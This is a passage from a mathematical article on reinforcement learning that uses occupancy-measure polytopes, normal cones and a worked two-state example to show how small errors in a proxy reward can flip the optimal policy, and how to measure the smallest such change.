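# How small reward changes flip the optimal policy: the geometry of occupancy measures

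## Policies as points in a polytope

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. People write the reward by hand or fit it to human judgements, and either way it usually only approximates what they want. The behaviour that scores best on the approximation is often also decent by the original standard, but a very small error in the reward can make a completely different behaviour score best. For problems with finitely many situations and choices, geometry shows exactly how this happens. Every way of behaving is a point in a flat-sided solid, the reward is a direction, and the best behaviour is the corner that lies furthest in that direction. If the direction turns slightly, the furthest corner may be at the other end of the solid.

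### Decision processes, true rewards and proxies

The standard model is the finite Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, a distribution μ over starting states, transition probabilities τ(s′|s,a), a reward R(s,a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, collects R(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability τ(s′|s,a). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1.

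Discounting multiplies a reward collected at step t by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The return J(π) of a policy π is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest return.

The reward that an agent maximises often differs from the reward that people care about. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating a reward function as a proxy for the true objective, since nobody can fully specify a complex task by hand. Fitting the reward to human feedback is also difficult, because the right data are hard to collect and interpret, and a learned reward that is accurate on its training data may become inaccurate once an agent optimises against it. The true reward and the proxy reward share an environment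 (the same states, actions and transitions) and differ only in the numbers in the reward table.

A two-state example with made-up numbers shows the problem. Each episode starts in state X or state Y, each with probability 1/2. In X, the agent can take action a or b, and both end the episode by moving it to a terminal state. The terminal state has one action, which gives zero reward and leads back to the same state. In Y, the agent can also take a or b, and both lead back to Y. The discount factor is 0.99.

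| | R(X,a) | R(X,b) | R(Y,a) | R(Y,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Proxy reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

The proxy is exactly right about X but swaps the two entries for Y. Each swapped entry is off by 0.05, a twentieth of the gap between the two actions in X, so someone checking the tables entry by entry could easily accept the proxy as good enough.

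### Counting discounted visits

Whether it is good enough depends on how often the agent runs into the wrong entries, and the occupancy measure keeps that count. For a policy π, it is the vector η with one entry for each state-action pair:

η(s,a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each entry of η is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γ^t. In the example, half of all episodes start in X and leave it after one step, so X gets 0.5 discounted visits. The other half start in Y and stay there, so Y gets 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 × 100 = 50. The terminal state gets the remaining 49.5. The policy doesn't affect these totals, only how the visits to X and Y split between a and b. If it takes a with probability p in X and q in Y, the five entries of η are 0.5p and 0.5(1 − p) for X, 50q and 50(1 − q)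 for Y, and 49.5 for the terminal state.

Return is then a dot product. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) × R(s,a). Weighting by γ^t and adding over time gives

J(π) = Σ η(s,a) R(s,a) = η · R.

Describing a policy by its occupancy measure η is useful because return is linear in η in every environment, with the reward R as the list of coefficients. Return is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities. For example, if a reward lies behind two doors and the agent opens each with probability p, it gets through both with probability p².

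Papers scale occupancy measures differently. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) multiply every entry by 1 − γ, so that the entries sum to one. Each entry is then the probability of finding the agent at that state and action at a random time drawn from a geometric distribution. The unnormalised entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in the example. Shapes and rankings are the same under both conventions, but every length and return differs by this factor, so using a number from a paper requires knowing which convention it follows.

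Going back from η to the policy is a matter of division:

π(a|s) = η(s,a) / Σ η(s,·), where the sum runs over all actions in s.

This works because η(s,a) is the total number of discounted visits to s times the probability of choosing a there. With η(Y,a) = 15 and η(Y,b) = 35, the policy takes a in Y with probability 15/50 = 0.3. The preprint by Karwowski and colleagues has an extra factor of 1 − γ in the numerator. This must be a slip, because the resulting "probabilities" add up to 1 − γ, which would be 0.01 in the example. The conference version, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), still contains it. Normalising η does not explain the factor, since it would then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The proof of the paper's main geometric result never uses the formula, so the slip does not affect that result.

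Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give the formula without the factor and prove that a policy produces a given η if and only if it satisfies the formula in every state with a positive visit count. In a state the agent never reaches, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the policy can do anything there. Policies that differ only in unvisited states therefore correspond to the same point. If every episode in the example started in Y, the choice between a and b in X would not change η.

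The count has to include actions because visits to states alone do not determine the policy, as a commenter pointed out on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the Alignment Forum post that announced the paper. In the two-state example, every policy makes exactly 0.5 visits to X and 50 to Y, so we could not tell the best policy from the worst by counting only state visits.

### The linear programme

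Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere: either the episode starts there, or the agent arrives from another state (or the same one) a step later, at a discount. For every state s′ this gives one equation,

Σₐ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) η(s,a),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s,a). Together with η(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, these are all the constraints there are. For Y in the example the equation reads 50 = 0.5 + 0.99 × 50, and for the terminal state 49.5 = 0 + 0.99 × (0.5 + 49.5).

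Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the equations by construction. Conversely, every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. To show this, we take a non-negative solution η, write d(s) for its total over the actions in s, and build a policy from η by the division formula, choosing freely in states where d(s) is zero. The equations then imply that d equals the starting distribution plus γ times the flow of d under that policy. With γ below 1, this linear system has exactly one solution. The policy's actual visit counts solve it, so d must be those counts and η must be the policy's occupancy measure. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same argument for problems that score a policy by its long-run average cost, but relies on the uniqueness of the stationary distribution instead of discounting.

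We also lose no generality by considering only memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state. An agent could instead act on its memory of the whole episode, or toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies depending on the result. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) includes the classical fact that for any such policy, there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore earn the same return under every reward function.

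So the set of achievable occupancy measures is the solution set of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Adding up the equations over all states shows that the entries total 1/(1 − γ), so the set is also bounded. A bounded set with flat sides is a polytope, and this one is called the occupancy polytope. Finding an optimal policy means maximising the linear function η · R over it. This is a linear programme, which efficient algorithms have been able to solve for decades.

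The polytope has fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, η has |S||A| entries, and the equations remove one degree of freedom per state, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The states in the example have different numbers of actions, so this formula doesn't apply, but subtracting the three equations from the five entries leaves two dimensions, one for p and one for q.

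### Why some corner is always optimal

The vertices (corners) of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues prove one half of this, that every vertex comes from a deterministic policy, by decomposing the occupancy measure η of a randomised policy. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised one also uses, and call its occupancy measure x. They then subtract the largest multiple of x from η that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry becomes zero, and the remainder, scaled back up, still satisfies all the linear equations. It is therefore the occupancy measure of a less random policy. They repeat this until the remaining policy is deterministic.

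Suppose a policy in the example takes a with probability 0.8 in X and 0.3 in Y. The deterministic policy "a in X, a in Y" can have weight at most 0.3, because the original policy takes a in Y with only that probability. The remaining probability splits into "a in X, b in Y" with weight 0.5 and "b in X, b in Y" with weight 0.2. The original point is the weighted average of these three corners. The same procedure works for any policy, so the polytope is the set of all weighted averages of the deterministic points, called their convex hull.

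The other half of the claim is that each deterministic policy sits at a corner of the polytope. Wu and colleagues show this by contradiction. If a deterministic policy's point were an average of two other points, both of those would have to be zero wherever it is zero, because non-negative numbers average to zero only if they are all zero. The policies behind those two points would then take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state it visits, so all three points would be the same. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves both halves for the average-cost setting, under the assumption that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern.

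Some vertex is then optimal for any reward. Every η is a weighted average of vertices, return is linear, so the return of η is the same weighted average of the vertices' returns, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. (If two vertices tie, everything on the segment between them is optimal too.)

This depends on the agent seeing the full state and on the objective being linear in η. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) recovers the deterministic optimum in the fully observed case, but shows that in some partially observed problems every optimal memoryless policy has to randomise. Milosevic and Scherf study nonlinear objectives, such as a bonus for varied behaviour. When such an objective is concave, the best point can easily lie in the interior of the polytope.

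The polytope has a great many corners. A process with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so a 10 × 10 grid with five moves per square has 5^100, or roughly 10^70. The linear programme for that grid has only 500 unknowns and 100 equations, so finding the best corner for one reward is routine, but listing all the corners to see which ones a slightly different reward might favour is infeasible. There can be fewer distinct corners than deterministic policies, because policies that differ only in states the agent never visits share a corner. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, the two numbers are equal if every state keeps a positive visit count.

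### The part of the reward that matters

Since the polytope is flat in some directions, part of any reward vector has no effect on which policy wins. Write the equations compactly as Aη = μ, where A is a matrix with one row per state. The difference between two occupancy measures is a vector v with Av = 0, and it is only along such vectors that one policy can differ from another. Any reward vector R splits into a piece along these directions and a piece at right angles to all of them. The first is the projected reward, and Karwowski and colleagues compute it by multiplying R by the matrix

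M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

The discarded piece has the form Aᵀν, where ν is a vector with one number per state. Its contribution to the return is η · Aᵀν = (Aη) · ν = μ · ν, which is the same for every policy because it does not depend on η.

Written out entry by entry, the discarded piece turns out to be a familiar object. Pick any function φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and add to the reward of each pair (s,a) the quantity

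γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) φ(s′) − φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping, which Wu and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Practitioners use it to give an agent hints along the way without changing the best policy. Over an episode, each step's γφ(s′) cancels the next step's −φ(s), leaving only −φ of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, the average of −φ over starting states. Karwowski and colleagues note that shaping terms are exactly the vectors at right angles to the polytope, so the projection removes all shaping and nothing else.

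(They also write the return itself as η times the projected reward. With the matrix above this is true only up to that shared constant, which is harmless for comparing policies but would matter to someone reading off the return of a single one.)

In the two-state example, give Y a potential of 1 and the other states 0. Both actions in Y lose 0.01 per step, so over 50 discounted visits every policy loses 0.5. With a potential of 1,000, both actions lose 10 per step, although the original gap between them was only 0.05. The reward table then looks very different and every return falls by 500, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. It is more dangerous to mistake different rewards for similar ones, which can happen when the same large shaping term is in both the true reward and the proxy. The two raw vectors then look almost identical, because the shared term is much larger than the disagreement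 about Y. Rewards should therefore be compared only after the projection. Karwowski and colleagues prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when their projections point in the same direction, provided every state is reachable. Otherwise, the matrix M keeps reward differences from states no policy visits, and two rewards can look different even though they agree in every state a policy can visit.

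In both X and Y, the two actions have the same effect on the next state, so the projection subtracts each state's average reward over its actions. The two tables in the example already average to zero in each state, so the projection leaves both rewards unchanged and removes none of the disagreement between them.

### The rectangle

The occupancy polytope of the example is a flat figure with four corners because the policy has two free numbers, p and q. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves 0.5 visits from (X,b) to (X,a), a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707. Raising q from 0 to 1 moves 50 visits from (Y,b) to (Y,a), a distance of √(50² + 50²) = 70.7. The two movements change different entries of η, so they are at right angles, and the figure is a rectangle a hundred times as long as it is wide. The long side depends on the discount factor because visits to Y grow as 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 it would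 be 7.07.

Each corner's return is the dot product of its visit counts with the reward table. For "a in X, a in Y" under the true reward, the return is 0.5 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.025 = 1.5.

| Action in X | Action in Y | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| a | b | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| b | a | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| b | b | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The true optimum takes a in both states and returns 1.5. The policy that maximises the proxy takes a in X and b in Y, which puts it at the other end of a long side from the true optimum. It returns −1.0 under the true reward, while choosing at random in both states returns 0. The policy that the proxy ranks last takes b in X and a in Y, and its true return is 1.0.

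Within the rectangle, both reward vectors point almost straight along the short side, because the entries for X are much larger than those for Y. The true reward tilts slightly towards one end of the long side, and the proxy tilts slightly towards the other. The true return rises by 0.707 per unit of distance along the short side, which is 0.707 long, so choosing the better action in X adds 0.5 to the return. It rises by only 0.035 per unit along the long side, but that side is 70.7 long, so choosing the better action in Y adds 2.5. The reward gap between the two actions is twenty times smaller in Y than in X, but Y gets a hundred times the visits, so the choice in Y affects the return five times as much.

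## Finding the rewards for which a policy stays optimal

In the two-state example, the true reward and the proxy differ by 0.05 in two entries of the table, yet their best policies lie at opposite ends of the rectangle. Other changes to the table, even some far larger ones, would leave the best policy the same. To see which changes alter the best policy, we can fix one corner of the polytope and find all the rewards that make it optimal. These rewards fill a flat-sided region described by a short list of linear inequalities.

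### The advantage test

Take a deterministic policy π and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward that it collects from state s onwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in s once and then goes back to following π. The advantage of a is the resulting gain or loss:

Adv(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

The action that π itself takes has advantage zero. If no other action has a positive advantage in any state, π is optimal. The reason is that the last two terms are a shaping term with V as the potential, which shifts every policy's return by −J(π), the average of −V over starting states. For any other policy π′ with occupancy measure η′, this gives

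J(π′) − J(π) = Σ η′(s,a) Adv(s,a).

Visit counts are never negative, so if no action has a positive advantage under π, no policy can have a higher return than π. This follows from the performance-difference lemma, which *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) credits to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford.

The converse follows from the same identity. If a has a positive advantage in s, let π′ take a in s and follow π everywhere else. All other terms in the sum are then zero, so the return rises by Adv(s,a) times the discounted number of visits π′ makes to s. This increase is positive as long as π′ visits s, which it must if episodes can start in any state.

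Testing whether a policy is optimal therefore takes |S|(|A| − 1) advantages, one for each action the policy doesn't take in each state. On the 10 × 10 grid with five moves per square, this means checking 400 advantages instead of comparing the policy with roughly 10^70 others. For a fixed π, V is also linear in the reward, so each condition Adv(s,a) ≤ 0 is a linear inequality in R.

These inequalities come from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their rewards depend only on the state. If we number the actions so that the policy takes action 1 everywhere, and write P₁ and Pₐ for the transition matrices of action 1 and another action a, the condition is

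(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

with one row per state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the fact that an optimal policy takes an action of the highest value in each state. The immediate reward is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels, and what remains is a comparison of the expected value of the next state. (The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is V.)

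In the two-state example, both actions in each state lead to the same next state. If rewards depended only on the state, every row would reduce to 0 ≥ 0 and every policy would be optimal. When rewards also depend on the action, the rows compare the actions' immediate rewards.

### From inequalities to a cone

The normal cone of a corner η is the set of rewards R for which R · η ≥ R · η′ at every point η′ of the polytope. The advantage inequalities imply all of these infinitely many inequalities. Each advantage inequality compares η with the corner that results from changing one action, and by the identity above, every other inequality is a sum of advantage inequalities with non-negative weights.

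The set is a cone because if η is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either. Adding any shaping term also keeps η optimal, so the cone extends without limit in every direction that the projection removes. Rewards in the same cone share an optimal policy but may rank other policies differently.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same cone in a form that holds for any starting distribution. A reward R is in the cone of η if there are numbers v(s), one per state, such that

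v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every pair (s,a), and μ · v = η · R.

The first condition makes v(s) an upper bound on what any policy can collect from s, and the second means that η attains the bound. If the policy visits every state, v has to equal V, and these are the advantage inequalities again. (Kim and colleagues also require the entries of R to be non-negative and to sum to one. This loses nothing, because adding a constant to the whole table and rescaling it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.)

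The two forms can give different results when the policy leaves some states unvisited. Suppose every episode starts in a hall, where one action ends the episode and the other leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. Each room has two actions, both of which end the episode. If ending the episode in the hall gives more reward than either room can, every policy that does so is optimal. But a policy must also specify an action for each room, and if it specifies the worse action in either one, the better action there has a positive advantage. The policy then fails the advantage test, even though it never reaches the rooms. It passes the test of Kim and colleagues because v can be higher than V in the rooms.

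### The four cones of the example

Let g_X = R(X,a) − R(X,b) and g_Y = R(Y,a) − R(Y,b) be the reward gaps between the two actions in each state. Under the policy "a in X, a in Y", switching to b for one step changes only the immediate reward, so Adv(X,b) = −g_X and Adv(Y,b) = −g_Y. The terminal state has only one action, so it adds no inequality. The policy is optimal exactly when neither gap is negative. Each of the other three policies also requires a particular sign for each gap, so the cones of the four policies are the four quadrants of the plane with axes g_X and g_Y.

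| Optimal policy | Gap in X | Gap in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a in X, a in Y | g_X ≥ 0 | g_Y ≥ 0 |
| a in X, b in Y | g_X ≥ 0 | g_Y ≤ 0 |
| b in X, a in Y | g_X ≤ 0 | g_Y ≥ 0 |
| b in X, b in Y | g_X ≤ 0 | g_Y ≤ 0 |

The true reward has gaps of 1 and 0.05, and the proxy has gaps of 1 and −0.05, so they are in adjacent quadrants. A proxy with gaps of 1,000 and 0.0001 would be much further from the true reward by any ordinary measure of distance, but it would have the correct optimum because both gaps have the right sign.

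The discount factor does not appear in the table. Changing it would lengthen or shorten the rectangle but leave the quadrants as they are. Normal cones depend on the directions of a polytope's edges and not on their lengths, so they show whether the optimum moves and nothing about how far. (In most environments the discount factor does affect the cones, because it changes how an action's later consequences weigh against its immediate reward. Here the two actions in each state have the same consequences.)

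### Crossing a switching boundary

Every reward has at least one optimal corner, so the cones of all the corners together cover the whole of reward space. They overlap only where corners tie. The standard name for this division is the normal fan, and Hidajat uses it to study problems in which the reward changes between episodes while the environment stays fixed. (These problems have a fixed number of steps, and the agent minimises losses, which reverses the signs but not the geometry.)

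In Hidajat's example of a film recommender, a viewer's tastes can change a lot without altering the best policy, as long as documentaries remain the best recommendation. But when the viewer is indifferent between documentaries and romantic comedies, a tiny change can make romantic comedies the better choice. Hidajat proves that the losses can move any distance inside one cone while an agent that keeps its old policy loses nothing. In a simulation with a single state, the losses moved a total distance of about 2,600 on average without leaving the cone, and an agent that kept its policy lost almost nothing.

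At a switching boundary, two corners are both optimal, and so is every point on the edge between them. In the example, g_Y = 0 is such a boundary. If g_X = 1 there, the agent should take a in X but can do anything in Y, so every point on one long side of the rectangle is optimal. If both gaps are zero, every point in the rectangle is optimal.

The optimum stays in place as g_Y falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, but once g_Y is below zero, the optimum is at the other end of the long side, a distance of 70.7 away.

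A disc has no corners. Its best point for any linear objective is the point on the rim in the objective's direction, so when the objective turns, the optimum slides along the rim by the same angle. On a disc with a diameter of 70.7, a turn of one degree always moves the optimum by about 0.62. On the rectangle, most turns of one degree do not move the optimum, but a turn that crosses a boundary moves it by the length of a side, either 0.707 or 70.7.

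### Which corners are neighbours

When the reward crosses a boundary where only two corners tie, the optimum moves along the edge between them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for problems with a long-run average cost, the policies at the two ends of an edge differ in exactly one state.

We can prove this by counting constraints. In a space with |S||A| coordinates, a corner is a point where |S||A| independent constraints hold with equality, and two corners share an edge if they have all but one of these constraints in common. Every occupancy measure satisfies the same |S| equations. In each state, the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies also share a zero entry for every action that neither policy takes, which gives |A| − 1 shared zeros if the policies take the same action there and |A| − 2 if they differ.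 Two policies that differ in k states therefore have |S||A| − k constraints in common, which is enough for an edge only when k = 1.

The count also holds for discounted problems if every policy visits every state, which is guaranteed when the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. Each corner then has exactly |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, one for each inequality in the advantage test.

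If some states can go unvisited, the count no longer holds, as the hall with two rooms shows. All the policies that leave at once share one corner. The policies that go on to a room have four corners, one for each combination of choices in the two rooms. These four corners form the square base of a pyramid, so the corner for leaving has four neighbours, although a policy in this environment allows only three single-action changes. For any edge, we can still find policies at its two ends that differ in only one state, because we can choose the actions in the unvisited rooms to match. But the agent's behaviour may change by more than one action. A single crossing can take it from leaving immediately to a particular pair of choices in rooms it had never entered.

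Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study discounted problems with several rewards and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Each point in their polytope lists a policy's return under every reward. They prove that the policies at the ends of an edge differ in one state "almost surely", meaning that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible transitions and rewards. The exceptions exist because this polytope is a projection of the occupancy polytope, usually into far fewer dimensions, and a special choice of rewards can flatten a higher-dimensional face into an edge. The occupancy polytope itself has no such exceptions under the same starting distribution.

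Along an edge, the policy randomises only in the state where the two ends differ, but the mixing probability can be far from the position on the edge. Suppose one policy makes d₁ discounted visits to that state and the other makes d₂. At the point that gives weight w to the first corner, the division formula from the previous section yields a probability of

w d₁ / (w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂)

for the first policy's action. With 50 visits against 1, the midpoint of the edge belongs to a policy that takes the first action about 98% of the time. The average-cost paper gives the same formula with long-run frequencies in place of discounted visits.

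Neighbouring corners can also be far apart. One different action near the start of an episode may send the agent to another part of the environment, which changes the visit counts in every state downstream. In the two-state example, two corners joined by a side are neighbours however long that side is.

A path through reward space normally crosses one boundary at a time. The places where exactly two neighbouring corners tie have one dimension fewer than reward space, so a path can easily cross them. The places where three or more corners tie have at least two dimensions fewer, and a typical path misses them, just as a random line across a map crosses many borders but almost never passes through a point where three countries meet. If every policy visits every state, each crossing then changes one action in one state. A new optimum that differs from the old one in many states therefore results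 from many crossings, although these may be so close together that they look like one.

The average-cost paper illustrates such a path with a sensor that reports on a moving system over an unreliable channel and incurs a penalty λ for each transmission. Whatever the value of λ, the best policy is to transmit once the time since the last successful report reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold by one changes the action in exactly one state, so policies with consecutive thresholds are neighbouring corners. When 30% of transmissions get through, the same threshold is optimal for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1, so solving the problem again for another λ in that range would return the same policy.

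Li and colleagues use adjacency to find every policy that is optimal for some positive weighting of the rewards. Their algorithm solves the problem once for a single weighting, then moves from corner to corner along the edges to find the rest. In their tests, with 5 or 8 states, up to 7 actions and three rewards, it recovered every face of the set they were looking for. The time needed to evaluate all deterministic policies instead grew exponentially with the number of actions. Someone unsure how to weight a few known rewards can use the algorithm to list every policy that the choice of weights could lead to.

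Rewards that people write by hand, unlike typical rewards, often already lie on a boundary between regions where different policies are optimal. For example, if a grid gives a reward only for reaching a goal, going up and then right may be exactly as good as going right and then up.

### Why the optimal policy jumps

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous at such ties. The proof also covers problems with continuous states and actions, as long as the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, bounded and with their endpoints included) and rewards and transitions vary continuously.

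If no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, the optimal value of any action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε in the two-state example. The set of optimal actions is less stable, because an arbitrarily small change can break a tie for the best action and make one of the tied actions suboptimal. A small enough change cannot, however, make a suboptimal action optimal.

The proof assumes that under some reward R₀ a state has at least two, and only finitely many, optimal actions, and that a fixed rule selects one of them, a. Xu takes another optimal action, b, raises its optimal value by ε, and leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged. The Bellman equation links each action's value to its reward and to the values of the next states, so Xu can solve it for a reward that produces these values. No entry of this reward differs from R₀ by more than (1 + γ)ε. However small ε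 is, b is now the only optimal action in that state, so the policy has to switch from a to b.

On the example's boundary g_Y = 0, the construction lowers R(Y,a) by 0.99ε and raises R(Y,b) by 0.01ε. The gap in Y becomes −ε, just across the boundary.

Randomising evenly among the tied actions does not remove the jump. With two tied actions, the probability of b goes from one half straight to one. (A bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, does remove it, at some cost in return.)

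Xu defines an optimal policy as one that takes the best action in every state, including states the agent never reaches. A tie in an unreachable state therefore counts as a discontinuity, even though switching between the tied actions changes neither the occupancy measure nor the return under any reward. In the occupancy polytope, only ties between different corners count.

Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward, provided that the best action is unique in every state for all rewards near the original one. A stronger result holds in a finite problem. If every alternative action has a strictly negative advantage, the advantages all stay negative after a small enough change in the reward, because they are continuous in the reward. The optimal policy is therefore locally constant and does not change until the reward reaches a boundary. The size of the change this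 allows depends on the distance to the nearest boundary, which the continuity theorem does not give.

The best achievable return is continuous in the rewards, so it can't be used to anticipate the jump in the optimal policy. In the example, if the two rewards in each state average to zero, the best return is 0.25|g_X| + 25|g_Y|. The policy flips as g_Y passes through zero. The formula has a kink there, but the best return is almost the same just before and just after.

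When a reward lies exactly on a boundary, the policy depends on how the agent breaks ties. Wu and colleagues study a designer who adds reward in selected states to steer another agent, and show that the outcome for the designer can depend on the other agent's tie-breaking. Moving the reward slightly further into the desired cone removes the tie, but if the designer has a limited budget or can change the reward only in some states, every reward the designer can reach may still leave a tie.

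## Measuring how small a change flips the optimum and what the flip costs

A reward fitted to data may lie very close to a switching boundary, though it rarely lies exactly on one. We can calculate the smallest change that flips the optimum from how much better the best corner is than the other corners and how far it is from them. The same distances limit how much a flip can reduce the true return.

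### The smallest change that flips the optimum

Let η* be the optimal corner under a reward R, and let η′ be another corner. The return gap between them is G = R · (η* − η′). Adding a change Δ to the reward shrinks the gap by Δ · (η′ − η*), so the corners tie when this dot product equals G. Among all changes of a given length, the most effective one points straight from η* towards η′. Its dot product is its own length times the distance between the corners. The smallest change that produces a tie therefore has length

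G / ‖η′ − η*‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest change that flips the optimum is the minimum of this ratio over the other corners, since any further step in the same direction makes the rival strictly better.

This formula suits errors that we measure by their overall Euclidean size. Someone who has checked the reward table entry by entry knows something different, namely that no entry is off by more than some ε. The worst such change raises an entry by ε wherever η′ makes more visits than η*, and lowers it by ε wherever η′ makes fewer. It closes the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute differences in visit counts, so the flip needs

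ε = G / Σ |η′(s,a) − η*(s,a)|.

Under the true reward in the two-state example, the optimum takes a in both states. The other three corners compare with it as follows.

| Rival corner | Return gap | Distance | Gap ÷ distance | Sum of differences | Gap ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in X, b in Y | 2.5 | 70.7 | 0.035 | 100 | 0.025 |
| b in X, a in Y | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b in X, b in Y | 3.0 | 70.7 | 0.042 | 101 | 0.030 |

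The choice in Y is worth five times as much return as the choice in X, yet the reward change needed to overturn it is twenty times smaller. Lowering R(Y,a) by 0.025 and raising R(Y,b) by 0.025 produces a tie. This change has Euclidean length 0.035 and is the worst one by both measures. The proxy in the example has errors twice this size in the same two entries.

Hidajat also interprets the distance between two occupancy measures as the largest difference in return that a reward of limited size can create between their policies. If every entry of the reward lies between −1 and 1, the policies at the two ends of the rectangle's long side can differ in return by up to 100, and those at the ends of a short side by at most 1.

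Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes the gap but not the ranking of policies, so it often makes more sense to express the smallest change as an angle. Dividing by the length of the projected reward MR gives

sin θ = G / (‖η′ − η*‖ · ‖MR‖).

In the example, the projected true reward has length 0.708, so sin θ is 0.035/0.708 = 0.05 and θ is 2.9 degrees. The proxy is 5.7 degrees from the true reward, and the boundary is halfway between them. Karwowski and colleagues prove a general version for any two policies. Some reward within a projected angle θ of a given reward reverses their order exactly when the gap between their returns, divided by the distance between their occupancy measures, is less than sin θ times the length of the projected reward. Their theorem allows angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula works only up to 90. At 180 degrees sin θ is zero, so the formula would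 rule out any reversal, even though the exact opposite of a reward reverses every strict preference.

In practice we have only the proxy, but we can do the same calculation from it. The proxy's optimum takes a in X and b in Y, and its gaps and distances are the same by symmetry. If we knew that every entry of the proxy was within 0.025 of its true value, we could be sure that the proxy's optimal policy was also optimal under the true reward.

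### Why checking the neighbours is enough

The minimum is taken over all the other corners, but checking the neighbouring ones is enough. As with the advantage test, the optimum stays optimal exactly as long as no neighbouring corner has a higher return, so a distant corner can never be the first to overtake it. In the table, the opposite corner of the rectangle needs a change of 0.042 to overtake the optimum, and "a in X, b in Y" overtakes it at a smaller change.

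The advantages also give the size of the smallest flipping change. Taking a different action a in state s once changes the agent's expected visit counts by some vector w, and the advantage of a is w · R. The neighbour that always takes a in s makes this deviation on each of its visits to s, so its return gap and its distance are both the single-deviation figures multiplied by the number of visits. The number cancels, and the smallest flipping change is

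|Adv(s,a)| / ‖w‖.

In Y, the advantage of b is −0.05, and w has entries −1 for (Y,a) and +1 for (Y,b). The ratio is 0.05/√2 = 0.035, as before. The fifty visits to Y affect how much return is lost when the policy flips, but not this ratio, so in this example the smallest change that flips the optimum is the same size at every discount factor.

A rougher test uses only the smallest gap in return between the best corner and a suboptimal one. Suppose each policy's return under the proxy is within δ of its true return. The proxy can then overstate a suboptimal corner's return by at most δ and understate the best corner's by at most δ. Hidajat concludes that if the smallest gap exceeds 2δ, a deterministic policy that is optimal under the proxy is truly optimal. If each reward entry is off by at most ε, returns are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the smallest gap has to exceed 2ε/(1 − γ).

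In the example, the smallest gap is 0.5 and 2/(1 − γ) is 200, so the rough test guarantees that the optimum is unchanged only for errors below 0.0025. The exact threshold is ten times larger. The rough test is stricter because it combines the smallest gap, which comes from the choice in X, with an error that would need a hundred discounted visits to build up.

### How one action can move the optimum so far

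Neighbouring corners can be far apart because changing one action can change every later visit. The agent may repeat the action, as it does on all fifty discounted visits to Y, or take it once and then visit different states.

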